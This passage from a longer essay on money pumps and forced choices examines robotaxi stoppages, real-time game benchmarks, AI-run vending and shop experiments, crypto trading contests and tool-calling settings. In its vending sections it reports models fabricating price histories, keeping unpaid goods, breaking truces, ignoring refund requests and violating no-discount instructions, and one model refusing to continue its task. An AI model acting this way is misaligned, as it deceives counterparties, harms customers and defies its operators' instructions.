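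The third baseline compares each action with doing nothing *for that one step*. The program is penalized once for moving the vase and gains nothing by returning it. In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) found the same pattern when they penalized changes in the program's ability to pursue other goals. Their method passed all five of their tests, and a version that used doing nothing from the start as its baseline failed only the vase test.

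The program takes the vase off the belt and then puts it back, which leaves the vase's owner worse off. The program itself gains from the exchange by the score its designers gave it, finishing with 44 points instead of the 5 it could have had. Its preferences are consistent, and the fault is in the penalty.

Krakovna and colleagues point out that measuring from one step of inaction has its own weakness. If the program is driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing means a crash. The program then gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it too. They suggest a baseline such as following the road, but add that it is hard to define one that suits every task. Later work has not removed the problem. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) still starts from a "distinguished baseline action", so somebody has to decide what counts as leaving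 things alone.

For a driverless car, a no-op need not be a null action, because sending no command to the steering wheel changes the car's situation. The car has to keep steering to stay in its lane. This is a form of renewal, like paying a coin for fresh milk, and it is usually available and takes little effort. A car can therefore be forced to act at every step and still be free to carry on as before.

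### When a driverless car stops

When a driverless car cannot or should not continue its trip, it needs to reach a stable state that engineers call a *minimal risk condition*. This is usually a stop, at the side of the road if possible.

A driverless car can stop where it is or pull over first, and the choice can matter a great deal. In October 2023 a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, which was owned by General Motors, stopped with a pedestrian underneath it and then pulled over, dragging her. Regulators revoked Cruise's permit and the company eventually ceased operations, as Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports. A stationary car has a null action, which is to stay where it is. In this case that would have been much better than pulling over, although pulling over is normally safer.

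The opposite problem arose on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, including its traffic lights. Robotaxis run by Waymo, Google's sister company, stopped at junctions across the city with their hazard lights on. Waymo said that its cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes send a request for a human to confirm, and they sent so many at once that the replies were delayed and cars waited in the road.

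Waymo's stopped cars caused problems, mostly for other people. At 5.46 p.m. the mayor, Daniel Lurie, texted Waymo's chief executive that one of its cars was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026). Waymo stopped taking passengers at 6 p.m. More than two hours later, the chief executive wrote that every car was either parked or heading back to base.

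The fullest figures come second-hand from GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of *Fast Company*'s review of public records. It reports evidence from public hearings that Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more nearly 1,600 times that day, and that people had to move about 60 of them by hand. One car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. California's Department of Motor Vehicles and Public Utilities Commission said soon afterwards that they were looking into the stoppages. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, wanted rules requiring companies to keep backup remote staff for such emergencies.

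A car that stops can also lose its chance to leave later. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo's cars got stuck in heavy traffic near the Presidio, a park in San Francisco. Some ran out of power and tow trucks had to remove them, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, says the cars had been idling and blocked traffic for hours. An idling car drains its battery and can't recharge until it gets out of the traffic.

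Unlike the car, the company can opt out by keeping its fleet off the streets. When heavy rain flooded the Bay Area on 18 November 2026, Waymo had already cut the number of cars in service, and it paused the rest at about 11 a.m. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* still lists one car blocking a flooded junction and another disabled elsewhere. San Francisco now keeps robotaxis away from large events, according to GSMinfo. Both measures depend on predicting trouble, and an agent with cyclic preferences can avoid some money pumps in the same way.

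None of these losses depended on how a car ranked its options. A car with perfectly consistent preferences would have waited just as long if it had the same doubts about a dark signal and the same overworked helpers.

### Games that go on while a model thinks

A language model can normally take any amount of time to answer and then end its turn. Since 2025, several research groups have tested what happens when the environment keeps changing in the meantime. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes games in which a default action takes effect if the model hasn't answered in time. A snake or a player crossing a busy road keeps moving in the same direction, and a cook stands idle. Thinking for longer therefore has consequences in the game, so delay is itself a choice, even if the model's reasoning doesn't account for it.

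An agent that thought at length before acting scored 0.92 out of 1 when the game moved slowly and 0.05 when it moved fast. In *The World Won't Wait*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) found that speed can also reverse the ranking of two models. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which took about 19 seconds to respond, beat a much faster model called Jev in five of six types of game when the game paused for it. When the game kept running, GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 1.51 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.51. While the game runs, the last command stays in force until a new one arrives. In one case, a left turn would have been safe for a snake, but the model took 824 milliseconds to choose it. The snake had moved on by then, and the turn killed it.

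Speed matters less when all players are equally slow. In matches between two models in *OmniGameArena* (2026), both sides had the same delay, which mainly led to low scores and draws and didn't change the ranking much.

*AutoPILOT* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring what a player loses by doing nothing. The researchers stopped all input to 120 browser games for 60 seconds and recorded what happened to the idle player. They then had GPT-6.1 Sol play each game both with the clock paused while it thought and with the clock running. In one setup, VISTA, the model can send only one action each time it thinks. In AutoPILOT, the researchers' own system, it can also write a small program that keeps playing while the model isn't thinking.

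| What happens to an idle player | VISTA, paused | VISTA, running | AutoPILOT, paused | AutoPILOT, running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loses the attempt, health or a life | 56.7% | 16.7% | 73.3% | 62.5% |
| Loses time | 55.8% | 37.5% | 63.3% | 60.0% |
| Nothing | 55.8% | 60.8% | 82.5% | 83.3% |

The figures are the share of games won. With VISTA, the running clock lowers this share most in games where standing still is dangerous, and not at all where it is harmless. The program that the model writes prevents most of the loss because, like a standing order, it keeps acting without a fresh decision each time. The table doesn't show how common dangerous games are, because the researchers chose 40 of each kind.

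An agent that never acted won no games, even those where inaction did no harm. One that pressed valid keys at random won 5.8%. Just as the hospital administrator saves nobody by leaving his budget unspent, a player who can do nothing without penalty can avoid harm that way but can't win.

It is also possible to take the null action away and see what happens. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, trained a small language model to play Frogger, in which a frog has to cross a road. They measured time in tokens, the pieces of words that a model produces as it thinks, so that a shorter step means a faster game. They compared three agents:

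| Agent | Tokens per step | Fails by inaction | Fails by action | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks for as long as it likes | 400 | 50.8% | 0.0% | 49.2% |
| Must act at every step | 400 | 0.0% | 2.8% | 97.2% |
| Decides when to act | 400 | 3.4% | 2.0% | 94.6% |
| Thinks for as long as it likes | 50 | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Must act at every step | 50 | 0.0% | 75.8% | 24.2% |
| Decides when to act | 50 | 19.0% | 11.7% | 69.3% |

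The agent can fail by thinking until a car hits the frog or by making a bad move. Having to act at every step does it no harm when the game is slow. When the game is fast, it makes a bad move in three games out of four, because it has to move before it has worked out where to go. An agent that can skip a few steps does far better, although it sometimes waits too long.

Some of that advantage comes from its training, in which it received new pictures of the road while still reasoning and practised on slow games before fast ones. The model was also small and the games were simple. Still, the result suggests that a null action can be valuable even when using it is risky, provided the agent uses it at the right times.

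These games are round trips. The frog has to cross the road and return to the square it started from, which earns it the maximum score.

### Forced actions and forced exchanges

In a forced exchange, in the sense that matters here, an agent must give up something it values and has no option of keeping or renewing it. To pump the agent, the exchanges must also bring it back to what it had before, with a loss it could have avoided. One could use "exchange" more broadly, for any step in which an agent swaps its present situation for the next one. The frog would then exchange one square for another, and a car would exchange each stretch of road for the next, but the word would also cover everything that happens to anything, including a stone rolling down a hill.

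Very few of the steps in these examples meet those conditions. A car loses almost nothing by turning its wheel slightly, and the turn usually helps keep it in its lane. A chess move does give something up, but the same position seldom recurs, and when it does, a player may have wanted it to.

A driverless car with cyclic preferences could keep changing lanes needlessly. Suppose that on a three-lane motorway it prefers the middle lane to the right because traffic there is faster, the left to the middle because fewer vehicles cut in, and the right to the left because its exit is coming up. If each preference is strong enough to justify changing lanes, the car may move across to the left lane, return to the right and start again, using up battery and annoying other drivers. A car with a consistent ranking would settle in one lane. As in the shop with renewals, the waste comes from the preferences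 and not from the need to act.

Even this assumes that the car judges lanes two at a time. A program that scores each lane and picks the highest would choose one of the three, and the scores can't form a cycle. Most programs trained by trial and error are meant to work similarly, by learning to maximise the total reward for a whole episode. If changing lanes reduces the reward, a lap that ends in the same lane with nothing gained lowers the total. A program might make such laps because it has learned badly, but then it has failed to follow its own ranking, like a Balancer pool that rounds the wrong way. A language model playing a game for the first time is a less certain case, because it may not have been trained on that game's score.

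If a car did start to overtake, drop back and start again, there would be more ordinary explanations to rule out first.

- It may have learned something new, such as that a lorry is coming the other way.
- Its estimates may be noisy and the two manoeuvres almost equally good, so that the winner changes from moment to moment. Making it switch only for a clear improvement would cure this.
- It may be acting on an old picture of the road, like the snake that turned too late.

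Researchers could use a simulator to distinguish between these explanations. They would hold the scene fixed, tell the program the penalty for each switch, and ask it to choose between every pair of manoeuvres. If its choices still formed a cycle, that would be good evidence of cyclic preferences. Zhao et al. and Pan et al. already rule out the third explanation by pausing the game so that it can't change before the program answers.

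The robotaxi incidents are not examples of such switching, because the cars in San Francisco stood still and waited, and Cruise's car made one manoeuvre it should not have made. The game tests don't show whether such switching happens, because they mostly record wins, progress and types of failure. A program that wasted a few seconds switching back and forth would score slightly lower, and the scores alone would not show why.

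The clearest back-and-forth movement in these tests is deliberate. In GPT-6.1 Sol's program for the shooting game *Praxis Fighter X*, the ship dodges nearby bullets. When there are none, it fires continuously while steering right for 22 steps and then left for 22, turning back early if it gets too close to the edge. The program won the game, although an economist who inferred the ship's preferences from its moves would have to conclude that it prefers both right to left and left to right.

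## Language-model agents running shops and trading accounts

A language model that runs a shop resembles the philosophers' trader much more than a car or a chess program does, because it buys and sells stock and pays bills. Since 2025, researchers have had such models run simulated vending machines, real shops and trading accounts holding real money. The model could usually refuse any particular deal. The settings differed mainly in how much the model lost by doing nothing and how long it could do nothing before the money ran out.

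### A vending machine that costs $2 a day

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025), founders of Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents in business, gave language models a simulated vending machine to run. The model starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It can search the web, email wholesalers, and check its stock and balance. It can also direct a second program that fills the machine, sets prices and collects the cash. When it has finished for the day, it can skip to the next morning. The run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the model fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row.

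Skipping to the next morning is a null action that costs $2. A model that only skipped days could pay this fee from its $500 starting balance for 250 days and would go bankrupt on day 260. Of the main models in the test, o3-mini lasted longest, at 222 days. An idle agent would still have had $56 at that point. A human who ran the machine for 67 days finished with $844, compared with the $366 an idle agent would have had.

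The fee works like spoilage, shrinking the agent's cash every day whatever it does, so it hardly ever justifies a bad deal. Suppose a wholesaler offers a deal that would lose the agent $5. The agent will be $2 poorer the next morning if it declines and $7 poorer if it accepts. The fee affects the choice only when the cash is nearly gone. An agent with a storeroom full of cola, no cash and nine days of unpaid fees should sell the cola for whatever it can get, even if its preferences are perfectly consistent, because bankruptcy would end its chance of earning any more.

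The model has no tool for closing the business, but in one run Claude 3.5 Sonnet acted as though it had closed it. It wrongly believed that its orders had arrived, so it failed to stock the machine. It also misread the rules and thought the business would fail after ten days without sales. After emailing increasingly urgent warnings to executives, it announced that it was closing down. When the $2 fee kept coming off its balance, it reported the charge to the FBI as a crime. It responded to repeated automatic messages to carry on by saying that the business was dead.

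Refusing to continue seems to have saved Claude 3.5 Sonnet money. The simulated clock moves forward when the model uses a tool, so a model that only writes replies should pay no further fees. Claude 3.5 Sonnet calculated that it had lost $24 and had $476 left, which matches the lowest final net worth that Backlund and Petersson report for it. If the clock moves only when a tool is used, a model that never used one would have kept its $500 until it ran out of messages. Four of the nine models finished with less than $500 on average.

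Many of the failures began when a model acted too early. The model tries to stock the machine on the morning of the delivery date in the supplier's email, although the goods may not come until later that day. When this fails, it looks for someone to blame. Waiting another day would have cost $2. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storeroom once, before the goods came, and then emailed the supplier every day with threats of legal action. Its deadline for payment shrank from 30 days to one second. One email demanded $30,926.50, including $154 for 77 days of fees, although the supplier had sent the goods. Haiku lost this money because of a false belief about its stock, which an agent with consistent preferences could also have held.

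Backlund and Petersson also varied the daily fee, using a weaker model, GPT-4o mini. With a fee of $5 a day, no run reached day 100, although an idle agent would have lasted until day 110. With no fee, the model sold no more than before and seemed to get stuck in loops of waiting for the next day. This was one model with five runs per setting, but it suggests that a free null action can let an agent drift as well as protect it from bad deals.

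### A full year in business

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* keeps the $500 starting balance and the $2 daily fee but extends the run to a simulated year. The fees total $730, so the model must sell something to reach the end. A model that only waits runs out of money after 250 days, and the test shuts it down on day 261.

Vending-Bench 2 also scores models differently. The original test counted unsold stock at its wholesale price, but the new version counts only the money in the bank at the end of the year. If a model has 100 unsold cans that cost it $1 each, they add $100 to its score in the original test and nothing in the new one. On the last day, it should therefore accept any price for them. The deadline is real, but the model knows the date a year ahead and can stop ordering in time, and any agent with the same goal would also sell off its stock.

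The latest results include three models that Andon Labs added on 24 September, in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Model | Average bank balance after a year |
|---|---|
| A model that only waits | Bankrupt on day 261 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
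| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |

The fee took about 5% of what GPT-6 Astra earned. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000. If that estimate is right, even the best model loses far more by missing good deals than by paying the fee to stay in business.

Some suppliers in Vending-Bench 2 try to cheat by quoting unreasonable prices or by promising one thing and delivering another. GPT-5.1 bought cans of soda at $2.40 and energy drinks at $6, and it paid one supplier that had gone out of business, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. The model could have declined and looked for another supplier. It may well have paid more than the cheapest available price, but that loss is due to its preferences only if it knew about the cheaper offer. Andon Labs blames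 too much trust in suppliers, and a buyer with consistent preferences and the same trust would also have overpaid.

As Bales would expect, these suppliers try to exploit the model by deceiving it rather than by finding a cycle in its preferences. The models also deceive the suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for.

### Agents that trade with each other

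In a version called Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can trade with each other. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 sold KitKats and Snickers to desperate competitors at a considerable markup. A competitor with an empty machine can refuse, but it then has nothing to sell and still owes $2 a day. If it could sell a box of chocolate bars for $20 before its next delivery, it should be willing to pay up to $20 for the box, even if a wholesaler charges $10. The seller can raise its price because refusing would lose the buyer money, but it could do so with any buyer in that position, whatever the buyer's preferences.

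The models also agreed to truces in their price wars, which any of them could break. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all its runs, while GPT broke two and Kimi broke one. Opus 5 could also ignore customers who wanted refunds. It paid them $8.54 in total over six runs, and in one run it reasoned that ignoring their emails carried no clear penalty. GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 in refunds and still won. Ignoring the requests cost Opus 5 nothing because the customers bore the loss, as the sellers did when market makers posted stub quotes.

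*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market with AI agents on both sides. Buyers search for businesses, make enquiries, sometimes negotiate, and then buy. Its purpose is to measure how much buyers and sellers gain and how easily they can be manipulated. A buyer that makes one purchase and stops may pay too much, but it cannot trade its way around a cycle of preferences.

A test in which an agent runs a business for months is a better place to look. *AutoVend* (2026), which tests agents that run vending machines, notes that a seller's decisions affect its stock and cash long afterwards. It lists several recent tests in which agents run online shops or a supermarket, including Business Arena, which traces gains and losses to particular actions. A final balance, like the scores in the game tests, can't show whether an agent wasted money by buying something, selling it and buying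 it again.

### Tungsten cubes

In 2025 Anthropic, with help from Andon Labs, let one of its Claude models run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Staff called it Claudius. *Project Vend*, by the programmer Simon Willison, quotes part of the model's instructions, which told it to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

Claudius, the language-model agent running Anthropic's shop, lost money. *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic's report on the second phase, says employees goaded Claudius into selling products, particularly tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. Claudius could have refused to give a discount, in which case the customer would have left and the shop would have kept the cube. In its review of the first phase, Anthropic said it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business, but thought most of the failures had clear remedies, including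 better models and a better set-up.

One could describe these sales as a preference cycle. Suppose the shop buys a cube for $100 and sells it for $50. If we infer its preferences from its trades, it prefers the cube to $100 and $50 to the cube. It presumably also prefers $100 to $50, which completes the cycle. Each time it buys and sells a cube this way, it ends up with no cube and $50 less.

There are at least three other ways to explain the same trades.

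- Claudius may have bought the cubes expecting to sell them for more. This would be a bad forecast.
- It may have valued the customer's pleasure as well as the $50. Its preferences would then be consistent, although they were not the ones its owners wanted it to have.
- A customer may have changed its mind. It would have refused $50 before the conversation and accepted it afterwards.

Andon Labs' experience with other shops points mostly to the second and third explanations. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven real vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. None of the agents running them made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in. The report says the agents often put pleasing customers ahead of profit because developers train such models to be helpful chatbots, not to run businesses. They gave discounts even when their instructions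 forbade it. Reminders about profit from staff or a friendly customer helped.

An agent that always valued pleasing customers above profit would not change its behaviour after a reminder. These agents seem to have shifted their priorities towards whoever had spoken to them last. Such an agent could lose money repeatedly if a customer persuaded it to sell a cube cheaply, a reminder led it to restock at full price, and the next customer persuaded it to sell cheaply again. Its preferences at any one moment might still contain no cycle. To test whether conversation shifts the agent's priorities, someone could ask for its lowest price before any customer has spoken to it, and again after a conversation that contains only flattery.

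### Fifty dollars of credit for a dollar

One of these shopkeepers, running on Claude 4 Sonnet, held a "Happy Hour" at which it sold everything for $1. A customer asked whether he could buy credit to spend later, and the agent offered him $50 of credit for $1. A second customer asked for a thousand of these. The agent sold him $50,000 of credit for $1,000 and let him pay the $1,000 out of that credit. After $13 of other orders, he had $48,987 left.

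The agent was selling credit for two cents on the dollar and accepting it as payment at full value. With those two exchange rates, a customer could turn a single dollar into a fortune:

| The customer pays | The agent gives |
|---|---|
| $1 in cash | $50 of credit |
| $50 of credit | $2,500 of credit |
| $2,500 of credit | $125,000 of credit |

This is close to a money pump, though nobody went that far. Yudkowsky's Alice loses apples in the same way, by trading fruit at inconsistent rates. Nothing forced the agent to trade either, since it could have refused each offer without losing anything.

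After somebody asked whether the Happy Hour made financial sense, the agent told Andon Labs that it had sold goods costing about $493,345 for $40, and asked whether it should revise some of the orders. It later cancelled orders from the Happy Hour. The sales were an error by the test that separated the Balancer pool from the candidate in the dean's office, because the agent dropped the exchange rates once it saw what they implied.

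The same report describes an agent that could have waited without losing anything. It was acting as chief executive of one of the shops and had customers asking for refunds, which Andon Labs' staff handle by hand. After 30 minutes without a reply from the staff, the agent logged the silence as a "nuclear" crisis and produced a pile of notes and tasks that served no practical purpose.

Anthropic's shop became profitable in its second phase, with newer models and better tools, although people could still manipulate it, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*. That December, Anthropic set up a similar kiosk in the newsroom of the *Wall Street Journal*, with a second agent as chief executive. The kiosk started with $1,000, and Futurism reports that it went broke buying things like a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish.

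### A shop with a lease

The office machines had few fixed costs compared with an ordinary shop. In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a store in San Francisco, Andon Market, and put an agent called Luna in charge. Luna runs on Claude models and started with a budget of $100,000. According to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026), the lab signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, which comes to $270,000. If the rent comes out of Luna's budget, then without any sales the rent alone would use up the money in just over 13 months.

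Luna can decline any supplier's offer, but the rent is due either way. Like the $2 fee, the rent makes doing nothing expensive, but it doesn't make any particular bad deal worth accepting. A human manager would owe the same rent. By September the store had made sales but was not yet profitable.

Luna's best-known mistake was failing to act when an employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it, and let the problem continue for months. It recommended dismissal only after the lab prompted it to search its memory for the policy. Lukas Petersson, one of the lab's founders, said that a human boss would probably have dismissed the employee much sooner. In July, Luna logged "no issue" when another employee opened the store 91 minutes late.

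Keeping an employee on is a null action, and here the shop was open for fewer hours as a result. A shopkeeper that refused every change would never be money-pumped, but it would make this mistake all the time.

### Trading accounts and the option to hold

Leaving a trading account alone costs far less than leaving a shop alone. In October 2025, the company Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrencies for just over two weeks, in a contest called Alpha Arena. According to *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, the models could only buy, sell short (which pays off if the price falls), hold, or close an existing position.

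A model could therefore always hold. Holding an open position carried the risk that the price would move against the model, as it did for the oil traders before their contracts expired, but a model that had never opened a position could simply keep its $10,000. That would have beaten four of the six contestants. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* and Benzinga's *ChatGPT Lost 63% Trying To Trade Crypto* give different figures for the losers, but both report that all four finished well below $10,000.

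| Account | Final balance (ForkLog) | Final balance (Benzinga) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | $12,232 |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 | $10,489 |
| *Left alone* | *$10,000* | *$10,000* |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | $6,919 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | $4,329 |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | $5,469 |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | $3,733 |

The contest was too short to provide much evidence of which model trades best. DeepSeek's account stood at $14,764 on 31 October, according to Datawallet's *Alpha Arena (Nof1 AI) Explained*, so it lost more than $4,000 in the last few days. In the next season, which ended that December, a Grok model made money in all four competitions, according to ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament*. It gained 12% on average, more than an account left untouched would have.

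Gemini made 238 trades in the first season, about 15 a day, and Claude made 38. Benzinga quotes Nof1 as saying that trading costs dominated the results of early runs because the models traded too often and took small gains that fees wiped out.

Suppose a model correctly predicts that a coin's price will rise by 0.08%. It puts its whole $10,000 into the coin and sells after the rise, paying a 0.05% fee on each trade. It makes $8 on the price but pays about $10 in fees, so it is back in dollars with about $2 less than before. If it does this a hundred times, it will lose about $200 even though every forecast was right.

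A model that keeps trading out of dollars and back again pays a fee on every trade, when holding would have cost it nothing. The exchange collects these fees without knowing anything about the model's preferences. This looks very much like a money pump, but a model can lose money this way without cyclic preferences, by leaving the fee out of its calculation.

A vending agent with a year of fees ahead of it has to trade at some point during the year, though it can choose which deals to make. Gemini chose to trade 238 times in a contest that didn't require it to trade at all.

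Nof1 logged the models' reasoning as well as their trades in Alpha Arena, so researchers could search the public records for needless trades. They could find cases where a model sold a coin and soon bought it back at nearly the same price, then compare what it had predicted each time. If its forecast had changed, the model was reacting to what it took to be news. If the forecast was the same and the model had allowed for the fee, a preference cycle would be a serious possibility, and researchers could check for one with the same pairwise test as for a driverless car that keeps changing lanes.

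## Language models that may decline and tests that forbid it

A language model that runs a shop or a trading account acts by writing text, and an ordinary program turns some of that text into orders. Whoever writes that program decides whether the model can decline to act. Researchers who ask models about their preferences make a similar decision when they choose which answers to accept, and some accept only "A" or "B".

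### From text to orders

OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, divides the process into five steps. In a shop they might go like this:

1. The shop's program sends the model a message with a list of tools, such as one that checks the stock and one that orders goods.
2. The model replies with a *tool call*, a piece of text that names a tool and fills in the details, such as 20 cans of cola.
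3. The program reads the call and places the order.
4. The program sends the result back to the model.
5. The model replies in words or makes another call, which takes the program back to step 3.

By default, the model may make no calls at all. If a wholesaler asks too much for cola, the model can write that the price is too high and end its turn. The shop keeps its cash, so this is a null action, and it costs only the small charge for running the model. (Words can commit a shop too if a customer relies on them, as with the agent that offered $50 of credit for $1.)

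The developer's program, not the model, places the order. Google's *Function calling with the Gemini API* assigns that step to the program and recommends checking with the user before carrying out any call with significant consequences, such as an order. If the program doesn't carry out the call, nothing changes, so the shop can have a null action even when the model has none, much as a monitoring system could pause some of Balancer's pools.

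An agent can repeat these steps many times without a person taking part. One of Google's developer tools repeats them automatically until the model makes no more tool calls. Other programs prompt the model to continue when it stops, as Vending-Bench did with the Claude model that treated its business as closed. That model could still reply in words, so the reminders didn't force it to trade.

The same goes for an agent that a program wakes every hour to look after a shop. If the agent may reply that there is nothing to do, it has a null action each time. If its instructions require a change to the stock or the prices every hour, it has to make one even when none is needed.

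### Settings that require a call

Developers can override the default, for example to make the model look up today's weather when it would otherwise answer from memory. Anthropic's *Define tools* describes four settings, and the other two companies offer close equivalents.

| Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Can the model avoid a call? |
|---|---|---|---|
| auto | auto | AUTO | Yes |
| any | required | ANY | No, but it picks the tool |
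| tool | forced function | ANY, with one function allowed | No, and the developer picks the tool |
| none | none | NONE | It cannot make one |

When a developer requires a tool call, Anthropic's system writes the opening of the model's reply so that it can only continue as a tool call. The model can't explain or object first, even if the user has asked it to. But this doesn't work when the model reasons before it answers, and Claude Mythos Preview doesn't accept required calls at all. In those cases the developer can only ask for the call in words, and the model can decline.

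A required tool call may still be harmless. In an example from LangChain's *How to force tool calling behavior*, a model has to call a tool when someone asks it what day it is. It has only arithmetic tools, so it adds 2 and 3. In LlamaIndex's *OpenAI agent*, a developer forces an agent to call a tool named "useless_tool" when the user asks what 5 times 2 is. Neither system gives anything up by making the call. A shop's agent that must make a call can check the stock again without changing its holdings.

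A required tool call is a forced exchange only if every available tool makes a trade. Suppose an agent has two tools, one that buys a can for $1 and one that sells a can for 90 cents, and must use one of them at every step. It can't end the series by not calling a tool, so the program needs another stopping rule, such as a limit of 1,000 calls. If the agent starts with no cans and wants to finish with none, it has to buy 500 and sell 500, and it loses $50.

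This is a forced sequence that returns the agent to its original holding, but any agent with the same aim would lose the same $50. The developer could prevent the loss by adding a tool that checks the balance, or by letting the agent order zero cans.

### Forms with no blank option

A developer can also remove the model's option to decline through the fields that a call must contain. OpenAI recommends a strict format in which the model has to fill in every field, and it can leave a field empty only if the permitted values include "null". OpenAI also suggests using fixed lists of values to rule out invalid entries, but a list that omits "none of these" also prevents the model from declining.

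A company might have a cleaning contract that runs out every month and a program that asks an agent to name a replacement. Because the programmer took "replacement" literally, the program lists only the two other local firms, so the agent must change firms every month. As with the shop without renewal, an agent with cyclic preferences could go round all three firms and pay more than it needed to.

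Adding the current firm to the list makes renewal possible again. Adding "null" lets the contract lapse, which is worse than renewal if the office still needs cleaning. So software can force a sequence of exchanges that the market does not, and a one-word correction can remove the constraint.

### Models that answer anyway

A null action also protects an agent only if the agent uses it. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) tests whether models know when not to call a tool. Its questions need live data, private records or specialised software, so a model can't answer them from memory. The model can call a tool, ask for a missing detail, admit that it can't help, or make up an answer, which is always wrong. Some questions come with a tool that nearly fits, such as one that gives access to a student's records when the user wants the student's grades.

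| Model | Makes the right choice of the four | Calls a tool when it has none |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 64.3% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 61.3% | 26% |
| GPT-4o mini | 54.2% | 41% |
| xLAM 8x22B | 48.3% | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.2% | 67% |
| Mistral-NeMo-Minitron 8B | 49.1% | 19% |
| The same, after training on such questions | 70.0% | 1.2% |

A model that picked at random would be right 25% of the time. The three OpenAI models answered 300 questions in their own words, and GPT-4 Turbo classified all the answers, including its own. For the other models, the researchers used 3,652 questions and compared how likely each model was to produce each of four prepared answers, so the two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable. According to the paper, only 18 of the 300 questions came without a tool, so the OpenAI figures in the last column are rough.

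The last two rows suggest that the problem comes largely from training. Public training data contains many examples of calling tools and few of declining to. Ordinary training with added examples of declining made the 8B model too cautious, and its score on a separate test of correct calls fell from 62.2% to 57.5%. Training it on pairs of right and wrong responses kept that score at 62.5% and nearly eliminated calls to tools it didn't have.

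*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions from 20 datasets, including more than 35,000 that nobody could answer properly. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog whose vet has prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't give the dog's weight. A good answer asks for the weight or points out that it is missing. The models' success at this ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to almost zero on a medical set. Larger Llama models did hardly any better than smaller ones.

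Training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. The two reasoning models in the comparison abstained 24% less on average than the models they came from, and they often invented the missing facts. They sometimes expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports the same pattern: reasoning models internally register that a problem has no solution, but their answers don't reflect this.

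Kirichenko and colleagues found that a training stage that rewards answers a program can check reduced abstention in one family of models. One likely reason is that such training usually rewards only right answers, so a model gets nothing for abstaining. Suppose a right answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer loses *c* points. A model with probability *p* of being right scores higher on average by answering when *p* > *c*/(1 + *c*). If wrong answers lose nothing, it should always guess. If they lose 3 points, it should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. A carefully written instruction increased abstention, though Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that instructions alone will solve the problem.

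All these scores come from models released in early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better. By July 2026, Anthropic was telling developers that Claude Opus 4.8 asks for clarification when it needs to, but that the smaller Haiku models may guess missing details. Researchers still use the older questions. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) tests two newer open models on the When2Call set to see whether signals early in a model's output track its decision to call a tool.

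Failing to abstain also doesn't always mean making a bad trade. A call to a tool that doesn't exist fails, and a wrong answer to a test question doesn't reduce anyone's holdings. The danger is greater when the tool is real and the model invents a detail, such as the quantity in an order. Even so, these results weaken the reply that an agent can always refuse, since many of these models were free to decline and answered anyway.

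### How forcing a choice can create a cycle

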